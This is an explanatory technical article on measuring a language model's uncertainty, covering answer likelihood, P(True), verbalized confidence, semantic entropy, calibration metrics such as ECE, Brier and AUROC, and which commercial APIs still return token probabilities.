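# Verbalized confidence and token probabilities as measures of a language model's uncertainty

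## What the signals are and how they are scored

A large language model's answers read just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so people who use them also want a measure of how likely each answer is to be correct. This measure, called confidence, is a number between 0 and 1 or a phrase such as "very likely". Researchers get it in two main ways. They compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words as it writes, or they ask the model to state its confidence. The two methods can disagree about the same answer. Which is more reliable depends on the model, its training and, to a surprising degree, how "reliable" is defined.

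### From a question to a confidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, use the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" as an example. A model that receives this question works on it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

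$$P(\text{token } k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often change. At $T=1$ the model's distribution is unchanged. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens.

Suppose "George" receives a probability of 0.80 and "Washington" 0.12, and the remaining 0.08 is spread across thousands of other tokens. The program picks a token (either the most probable one or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities), adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next token. After "George", "Washington" might receive 0.98. Each of these figures is a token probability, and its logarithm is a logprob.

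Answer likelihood is a confidence score computed from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. In the simplest case, it is the product of those probabilities. If a model gives "George" a probability of 0.80 and then "Washington" 0.98, the answer "George Washington" scores 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78. When token probabilities aren't available through the interface, researchers ask the model the same question many times and use the sampled answer frequency, which is the share of samples that give the same answer.

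In self-evaluation, the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, such as "George Washington", asks whether it is true or false, and measures the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath and colleagues named this probability P(True). They also trained models to predict, before seeing a proposed answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. This prediction is called P(IK), for "probability that I know".

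Verbalized confidence is a probability or a phrase expressing likelihood that the model writes in its output, such as "Confidence: 61%". In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write such statements about its own answers to arithmetic problems.

These signals differ in what they measure. Lin and colleagues noted that token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, so a claim with many paraphrases may have a low probability in every one of them. For example, "Washington" alone would also have been a correct answer, and its 0.12 counts towards the same claim as the 0.78. P(True) and verbalized confidence are about the claim itself, while P(IK) is about the question, whatever answer the model goes on to give.

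A model's training also affects its token probabilities and verbalized confidence. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* that base models often have well-calibrated probabilities for the answers they generate, because this training favours probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. They also observe that verbalized confidence generally requires further training to follow instructions; base models did poorly at it in their early experiments. Most models in public use have had that training and then preference fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards outputs that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tian, Mitchell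 and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the RLHF objective encourages a model to put probability on the most preferred answer rather than match the relative frequency of possible answers, so there is reason to expect the token probabilities to be less well calibrated. Some developers then train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer, which makes it a reasoning model.

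### Calibration and its usual measure

A signal is calibrated when its confidence agrees with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

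Calibration is a property of a set of answers and doesn't guarantee that the confidence in any one answer is right. It is also distinct from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from 1998 with a much deeper one from 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

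Scoring these signals requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Correctness is easy to judge for multiple choice or arithmetic and harder for free text, where a grader has to accept both "Washington" and "George Washington".

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and two signals measure its confidence in each. Signal A is 0.60 for every answer. Signal B is 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 for the right answers, and 0.93, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.91 for the wrong ones.

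The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten bins of equal width, all of Signal A's scores fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. Signal B's scores also fall in a single bin, from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.947, but accuracy is still 0.60, so Signal B's ECE is 0.347.

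The second figure depends on how the answers are binned. For the same signal, Signal B, twenty equal-width bins give an ECE of 0.367, two bins of five answers each give 0.377, and a separate bin for every distinct value gives 0.389. Inside a wide bin, confidence that is slightly too low on the right answers offsets confidence that is far too high on the wrong ones, and narrower bins remove this offset. Having only ten answers exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in real evaluations. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the binned estimate as biased upwards, dependent on the choice of bins, and inconsistent, meaning that more data need not bring it to the true value.

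Bins that hold equal numbers of answers seem to work better than bins of equal width. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that equal-number bins gave less biased estimates on data simulated from three image-recognition benchmarks. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so ECEs from different papers are not strictly comparable.

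A larger problem is that ECE doesn't measure whether a signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Signal A gets a perfect score even though it contains no information about which four answers are wrong. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an equivalent example in which seven of ten images show cats, and a classifier that outputs "cat, 70%" for every image has an ECE of 0.

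Lin and colleagues included a baseline that assigned the same probability to every question, chosen on the training set. On their multiplication and division problems, this constant had a calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for GPT-3's answer likelihood, so it would rank as the better measure on calibration error alone. They used a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers.

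### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Lower is better, and Signal A scores 0.24 while Signal B scores 0.339. A signal that is always 50% would score 0.25, so Signal B does worse than that, even though it gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one.

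An old result from weather forecasting explains how that can be. Let $c_i$ be the share of right answers among all those with the same confidence as answer $i$. The Brier score then splits in two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(1-c_i)$$

The first sum is calibration error. What remains in the second is uncertainty that the signal has failed to resolve. For Signal A the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.24. For Signal B the first is 0.339 and the second is 0. A table that converted old confidences into new ones could therefore remove Signal B's entire loss, whereas no table can help Signal A, since it has only one value to convert. (With ten answers this is too easy, because nearly every value occurs once. On real data the conversion has to prove itself on answers that played no part in making it.)

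A single Brier score does not show how much each part contributes. It also depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so comparing scores from different test sets can be misleading. A constant confidence equal to the accuracy $a$ scores $a - a^2$, which is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, although a constant does not separate right answers from wrong ones in either case. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows the same problem in simulated medical forecasts. Predictions of osteoporosis that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect predictions of who smokes scored 0.168 because smoking was harder to predict. A low Brier score therefore does not prove good calibration, and the score is best used to compare signals on the same questions and the same answers.

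### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, wager that the correct one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the wager wins. With $n_+$ right answers, $n_-$ wrong ones, and half a win for each tie,

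$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}(p_i > p_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(p_i = p_j)\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Signal B wins all 24, for an AUROC of 1. Signal A ties all 24, for an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

The half credit for ties matters for verbalized confidence because ties are common. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for their confidence on mathematics problems and found that most responses clustered on a few high values, with fewer than 5% below 0.5. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only outright wins, so taken literally it would give Signal A a score of 0.

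AUROC depends only on the order of the values, not their size. Subtracting 0.9 from every value of Signal B moves the values for right answers to between 0.04 and 0.09 but leaves the AUROC at 1. Many papers shorten AUROC to "AUC", but Tian and colleagues use "AUC" for the area under the curve that relates accuracy to the share of questions answered, so the two are not interchangeable.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
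|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins (lower is better) | 0 | 0.347 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.339 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones are separate properties, and a signal can score well on one and as badly as possible on the other. Training can also improve one without the other. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a reward that penalised the squared error of its written confidence, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The few confidence values the model used most often had shifted closer to its average accuracy, but it had not become better at giving wrong answers lower confidence. A signal called "better calibrated" on the basis of ECE alone may have improved only in this way.

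### What people use the numbers for

One use is deferring to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of an automated diagnosis that should go to a doctor when the network's confidence is low. Abstaining is similar, except that the system withholds the answer and nobody else steps in. Both uses depend mainly on how the signal ranks the answers. Someone with time to check four of the ten answers would catch every error by checking the four that score lowest on Signal B, but with Signal A they could do no better than pick at random. The size of the numbers also matters if the cut-off is chosen in advance. For example, a rule to refer every answer scoring below 0.8 to a doctor would refer none of them under Signal B.

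When a signal is used to show a user how far to trust an answer, its exact value matters because the user reads the number itself. Signal B would attach "92%" to a false statement. Signal A would at least be accurate on average, but the user would learn nothing about the particular answer. This matters because people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and double-check a right one that sounds hesitant, according to research cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

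Developers offer little help in choosing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, and name the GPT-4 technical report as an earlier exception. Anyone who needs these figures for most current models therefore has to measure them, using whatever signals the model's interface provides.

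## Which signals the model's interface allows

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can read every number it computes, but someone who uses a company's API (application programming interface, through which programs send requests to a hosted model) gets only what the company sends back. Projects therefore often choose a signal based on what they can access, before anyone has compared how well the signals work. Most of the signals are unavailable for the strongest models of late 2026.

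### Four levels of access

Access to a model's full weights, the numbers set during training, allows the most signals. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability of any text in any context, even text the model would not have written. They can also read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes before making a prediction, and train a small classifier (a probe) on them. P(IK) requires this level of access because it involves training the model itself or a part added to it.

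Some hosted interfaces return the logprob of each token the model writes and of a few alternatives at the same position. These are enough to compute the likelihood of the model's own answer and usually P(True).

If an interface returns only text, a user can still measure the sampled answer frequency. The user can also roughly estimate P(True) by asking the model repeatedly whether an answer is true and calculating the fraction of replies that say "True". With 20 samples, this estimate moves in steps of 0.05, so it can't distinguish 0.98 from 0.99.

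Verbalized confidence is the only signal available from a single text reply. This applies to people using a chat application and to developers who don't have the time or money for more calls.

| Signal | Least access needed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text | 1 if the model states it with the answer, 2 if asked afterwards |
| Sampled answer frequency | Text, with repeated sampling | 1 per sample |
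| P(True), estimated by counting | Text, with repeated sampling | 1 for the answer, then 1 per sample |
| P(True), read directly | Probabilities of generated tokens and some alternatives | 2: the answer, then the judgment |
| Answer likelihood, model's own answer | Probabilities of generated tokens | 1 |
| Answer likelihood, supplied answer | Weights, or a server that returns probabilities for the prompt | 1 per supplied answer |
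| P(IK) | Weights | 1, after a separate training run |

Fine-tuning services fall between these levels. For example, Google made fine-tuning of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model generally available in November 2026, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). A customer could train such a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. If the service does not return token probabilities, the customer would receive that prediction as text, which is a form of verbalized confidence.

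### Scoring an answer the model did not write

Sometimes the answer that needs a score comes from a person, another model or a list of options. Suppose someone proposes "Abraham Lincoln" as the first president of the United States. If each name is one token, its answer likelihood is

$$P(\text{Abraham} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{Lincoln} \mid \text{question, Abraham})$$

Getting token probabilities for a proposed answer is easy with access to the model's weights. The program feeds in the question and the answer as one text, the model predicts the next token at every position in a single pass, and the program looks up the two probabilities it needs.

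A hosted interface that reports only on generated tokens and their alternatives makes it much harder to find the probability of an answer the model did not give. For example, the model may write "George" while the interface lists "Abraham" as an alternative with a probability of 0.01. The model then continues from "George", so the interface never returns the probability of "Lincoln" after "Abraham". To get it, the developer would have to make the model continue a reply that begins with "Abraham". That takes an extra call for each token, and it works only if the interface accepts a partly written reply and every token of the answer appears in the list of alternatives. Repeated sampling is a poor substitute, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples.

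Developers usually get around this by putting the proposed answer into the question. They can label the options A to D and read the probability of each letter, or use P(True). The probability is then for a token the model generates, but it is no longer an answer likelihood.

### What a short list of alternatives loses

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. The logprobs are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Raising $e$ to each logprob gives probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. They add up to about 0.990, and the remaining 0.010 belongs to tokens the interface did not list.

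If the interface lists the $k$ most probable tokens, with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_k$, then the probability $q$ of any unlisted token has an upper limit:

$$q \le \min\Bigl(p_k,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\Bigr)$$

In Dong's example, no unlisted token can have a probability above 0.004, so the missing tokens hardly matter. They matter much more when the list is very short and the model is unsure. Suppose a model judging a proposed answer writes "False" with a probability of 0.55, and the interface returns no alternatives. P(True) could then be anything from 0 to 0.45.

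A list of 20 alternatives greatly narrows the range of probabilities a missing token could have. If "True" isn't among the 20 most probable tokens, its probability is at most 1/21, or about 0.048, because at least 20 other tokens are as probable or more so. An error of that size does little harm to calibration, but it can still lower AUROC, because all the answers with "True" missing from the list get the same score. A smaller problem is that "True" and "true" are usually separate tokens that express the same judgment, and the list may include one and omit the other.

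Truncation also makes it impossible to calculate the exact value of any measure that uses the whole distribution, such as entropy, which describes how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI ties access to token probabilities to reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the parameters that request logprobs unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper alternative, have no "none" setting, so developers can't get token probabilities from either. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, and the rule implies that logprobs work at that setting.

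To get token probabilities from GPT-6 Luna, developers have to turn its reasoning off, so the probabilities apply to answers the model gives without reasoning. If the finished product uses reasoning, its users may see different answers.

The restriction is older than GPT-6. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces it to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

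Even where OpenAI's interface accepts a request for logprobs, it has not always returned the full result. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but the other three gave a server error when asked for two or more. The same user found that leaving out one of two required parameters produced a successful reply without logprobs. A second user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These are users' tests, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since, but they are a good reason to try a few requests before designing a system around logprobs.

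Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API, but they can't get logprobs this way. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores both parameters that request them and always returns an empty logprobs field. It raises no error, so a program moved over from OpenAI's API could keep running without its confidence signal.

Those rules cover only the compatibility layer, not Anthropic's native API. But Anthropic directs developers to its own tools for several other features the layer lacks, such as prompt caching, and doesn't do so for logprobs. This suggests that the native API doesn't return them either.

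### Google's change of course

Google has gone from promoting logprobs to withdrawing them. Access was unreliable early on. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported hitting a daily limit after three calls, and another could not get logprobs from several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models. On 16 July 2025, Dong, an engineer at Google, announced logprobs on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. Developers could request the logprob of the chosen token and of 1 to 20 alternatives.

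The feature soon began to disappear again. In October 2025, users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that the Gemini API, which is separate from Vertex AI, had stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Flash from one day to the next. One of them could still get logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. In early 2026, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that Vertex AI had also stopped returning logprobs for the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They received an error stating that these models did not support logprobs, although the same requests had worked until that day.

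All of this comes from users. The closest thing to an official position is a forum reply from the second half of 2026. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether logprobs were missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash because of a bug or by design. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied that the system was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

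Google has not updated all of its documentation on log probabilities. *Content generation parameters* had a section on them in December 2025, but the Japanese edition from September 2026, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, has none. In late October 2026, *Generate content with the Gemini API* still listed both logprob parameters, with no note limiting them to certain models. That reference also covers Gemini 4, the newest generation, so a developer would have to test whether those models return logprobs.

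Using an older model to get logprobs is also becoming harder. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google (2026) announced in its Gemini API changelog that from 18 September only previous active users of the 2.5 models could keep using them. New users of that API therefore can't use the last generation known to return logprobs.

Google now sells a model that may partly replace them. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google released Gemini Decision 1 on 11 November for "calibrated" yes-or-no, categorical and rubric-based decisions. If the model returns a probability with each decision, developers could use it to judge proposed answers much as they use P(True). However, "calibrated" is Google's own description, so developers would need to test the model's calibration on their own questions.

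### Why providers withhold probabilities

One plausible reason for withholding token probabilities is to prevent model extraction, since they carry much more information about a model than its text does and could help a competitor train a copy. But no reason appears in OpenAI's instruction to remove the parameters, Anthropic's table, or the reply to J_Kvt. The user who traced OpenAI's restriction to o1-preview guesses that the company wanted to hide information about special tokens.

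One forum reply offers a partial explanation for why Google's newer Interactions API has no logprob settings. LossFunctionary had asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, and the reply said that Google had removed "candidates", the list of alternative responses, so that developers would get the single best answer directly. The older interface puts logprobs inside each candidate, so removing the list removed their place in the response. But a single answer has token probabilities too, and Google could have returned them elsewhere. The choice affects many developers, since The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that this API is now the standard way to use Gemini, although the older interface still works.

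### Limits on repeated sampling

Providers restrict sampling as well as token probabilities. OpenAI's rule on reasoning effort requires developers to leave out temperature along with the logprob parameters. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. Anthropic's compatibility layer caps temperature at 1, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any lower value when called through it.

Anthropic's fixed temperature of 1 interferes little with measuring uncertainty by sampled answer frequency. That frequency is supposed to reflect the model's own distribution, which sampling at temperature 1 does. A lower temperature would make the samples match each other too often. However, developers can't take the most probable answer at temperature 0 and then sample at 1 to see how often the samples match it.

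Cost is the more serious limit. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request, so collecting 20 samples requires sending the question 20 times. Google's older interface can return several answers to one request and charges for the question only once, but returning several answers is still a preview feature.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Examples are Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Every signal in the table is available for these models, including the likelihood of a supplied answer and P(IK).

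Even with an open model, the software that runs it can limit which probabilities a researcher gets. *Text Generation Inference* (TGI) is a program from the company Hugging Face that serves open models through an interface much like a commercial one. According to an answer in *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, TGI returns logprobs for generated tokens if the user requests details. Scoring a supplied answer requires logprobs for the prompt, which the user has to enable with one option when starting the server and another in the request. Even then, TGI normally returns scores only for a chosen number of top tokens, not for the whole vocabulary. A researcher who needs the full distribution has to run the model directly in their own code.

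Access to token probabilities depends on how someone runs a model as well as on which model it is. Users who download Gemma 4's weights can compute all of its token probabilities, while those who use it through Google's Gemini API get only what the API returns. Researchers can use downloaded weights to study token probabilities in detail, but their results don't necessarily carry over to a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, which was trained differently and whose probabilities outsiders can't check.

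## Reading confidence from the probability of the answer

When an interface returns logprobs, researchers still have to convert the per-token values into a single score for the answer. They commonly do this in four ways, which can give very different scores for the same answer.

### Four scores from the same tokens

Suppose an answer $s$ to a question $x$ has $N$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after the question and the tokens before it. The program requests logprobs along with the reply, discards those for any text around the answer, and combines the rest. The most direct score is the product:

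$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i = \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities (logprobs) instead of multiplying the probabilities, because a long product can become too small for a computer to store. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the logprobs are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693. Their sum is −1.022, the natural logarithm of the product, 0.36.

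Strictly, 0.36 is the probability that the reply begins with these three tokens. The probability that it also ends there is 0.36 times the probability that the next token is the one marking the end of the reply. Without that factor, "George" would score 0.80 as a complete answer in the example of the first president, although the model almost always goes on to write "Washington".

The length-normalized likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

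$$\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Bigr)^{1/N} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

For the same answer it is 0.71, the probability that each token would need if all three were equal and had the same product.

The first-token probability is $p_1$, here 0.9. It is a reasonable measure when the first token mostly determines the answer, as it often does when the answer is a surname or a year. It is not very informative when every plausible reply starts with "The" or "It", and in this example it leaves out the last token's probability of 0.5.

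For multiple-choice questions, the program reads the probability of each option letter at the point where the answer begins and divides by their total:

$$\tilde P(\text{B}) = \frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})+P(\text{C})+P(\text{D})}$$

If the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.15, 0.60, 0.03 and 0.02, they total 0.80, and B's score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that would have started some other kind of reply. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) used this score for multiple choice and the length-normalized likelihood for open answers.

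Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters changes little when the letters hold nearly all the probability. When they hold almost none, it turns tiny probabilities into a score that looks confident. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) therefore chose for each model the prompt that put the most probability on the letters. They had to leave out the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B because no letter appeared among its 20 most probable tokens. The four scores also add up to 1 even if every option is wrong, so each score is only relative to the other options listed.

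### What length does to the score

If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product of the probabilities is 0.36 for a 20-token answer and about 0.00004 for a 200-token answer. The geometric mean, which normalizes for length, is 0.95 for both. Whether this normalization helps depends on the questions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as an assumption that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. They found that it made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage with answers of varying length, but none on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are mostly single words or very short phrases.

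The geometric mean can also be high when the one token that matters has a low probability. For example, if 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the name that answers the question has 0.2, the product is 0.17 but the geometric mean is 0.91.

Nikas and colleagues report a particularly bad result for this score. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on AmbigQA, a set of questions that often have more than one reading. The score's smooth ECE, a version of ECE that replaces bins with a smoothing function, was 0.543. Only 42.6% of the model's answers exactly matched a reference answer, so assigning a confidence of 1 to every answer would have given an error of 0.574. The likelihood was hardly better calibrated than that. However, ambiguous questions are a hard test, and exact matching marks some right answers wrong because of their wording.

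### A likely wording and a likely claim

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France and it replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. The most likely reply has a probability of only 0.5, which understates the model's confidence in Paris because the first two replies mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.8. The probabilities of the individual replies don't show which ones share a meaning.

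This gap between wording and claim, which Lin and colleagues pointed out, is the main weakness of answer likelihood. Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a meaning $c$ as the sum over all the strings that express it:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute exactly the total probability of every way of stating the right answer in free text, because there are too many paraphrases to list. Kuhn and colleagues give this as their reason for scoring methods by AUROC rather than by the Brier score, which would require that total.

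The problem also affects AUROC, because it distorts the ranking of answers across questions. A question whose answer is a year has few natural phrasings, while one that asks for a cause has many, so the year will tend to get the higher likelihood even when the model is equally likely to be right about both. Length normalization doesn't help. If "It is Paris" has three tokens, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.67, which puts it above "Paris", and the scores of the three replies add up to 1.37, so they are no longer probabilities.

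Even the 0.8 is only the probability that the model will give Paris as its answer. It matches the chance of being right only if the model is calibrated over meanings, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it with a probability close to 1.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and checked whether a confidence score stayed steady when only the wording changed and moved when the meaning changed. They tested 10 methods, including sequence likelihood, on 11 models. Most of the methods gave steady scores across rewordings but often failed to give different scores to answers with different meanings.

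The usual measures can miss this second failure. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that reflects only the difficulty of the question. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, even though it would give "Paris" and "Lyon" the same confidence as answers to the same question.

### Counting answers by meaning

Sampled answer frequency estimates the probability of a meaning without needing a list of its paraphrases, if the program groups the $M$ replies by the claim they make before counting them. For example, if ten replies to the Paris question consist of five of "Paris", three of "It is Paris" and two of "Lyon", Paris has a frequency of 0.8.

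Grouping is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. For free text, Kuhn and colleagues put two replies in the same group if each entails the other when read with the question. The question is needed because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail anything about France. They used a small language model trained to recognise entailment, and compared each new reply with only one member of each existing group. On 300 hand-labelled replies, the small model was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA.

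Some cases have no correct grouping. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a model that gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another. The paper's program counted these as different answers and flagged the model as uncertain. For most purposes the difference wouldn't matter, but a user who needed the exact day might want the flag.

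The frequency is also only an estimate. If the true probability is $p$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the frequency of that answer in $n$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.8$ and ten samples, this is about 0.13. All ten samples will give the answer about 11% of the time, and six or fewer will give it about 12% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so 40 samples bring it down to 0.06. The formula is no use when all ten samples agree, because an observed frequency of 1 gives an error of zero, even though the true probability could still be about 0.75.

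Using the same samples to choose the most frequent answer and estimate its probability biases the estimate upward. If the model is evenly split between two answers, one will usually lead by chance in a batch of ten samples, and the leader's frequency will average 0.62 rather than 0.5. Choosing the answer first and measuring its frequency on fresh samples avoids this bias but requires more calls.

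### Semantic entropy

Frequency describes one answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, describes how widely the model's replies spread over different meanings:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

For the Paris question, the entropy over meanings is 0.50, and the entropy over the three separate strings is 1.03. The entropy over meanings would be 0 if every reply meant the same thing. It isn't a confidence between 0 and 1, so calculating its ECE requires converting it to one first. It is also the same whichever answer the system gives. A system would get 0.50 whether it replied "Paris" or "Lyon", although the sampled frequencies of those answers are 0.8 and 0.2.

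Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models that were modest by 2023 standards. With ten samples per question from the largest model they tested, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten replies did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but worse on CoQA (0.66).

Farquhar and colleagues ran the larger test that made semantic entropy well known. They tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, ranging from trivia and biomedicine to arithmetic. The models did not see the passages that some of the sets supply. For each of 400 test questions per set, the model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which the researchers graded, and ten more at temperature 1, from which they computed the entropy. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set,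 semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for length-normalized entropy over strings, and 0.687 for a classifier modelled on P(IK).

The 0.1 difference between the two entropies is a fair estimate of how much grouping by meaning helped these models. Token probabilities contributed much less. A discrete version, which replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in each group, performed about as well as the full version, so the method also works through interfaces that return only text.

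Paragraphs need an extra step, because two sampled biographies of the same person may simply cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. They treated a claim as suspect when the entropy over those answers was high. The discrete version of the entropy measure beat an adapted P(True) on AUROC here too.

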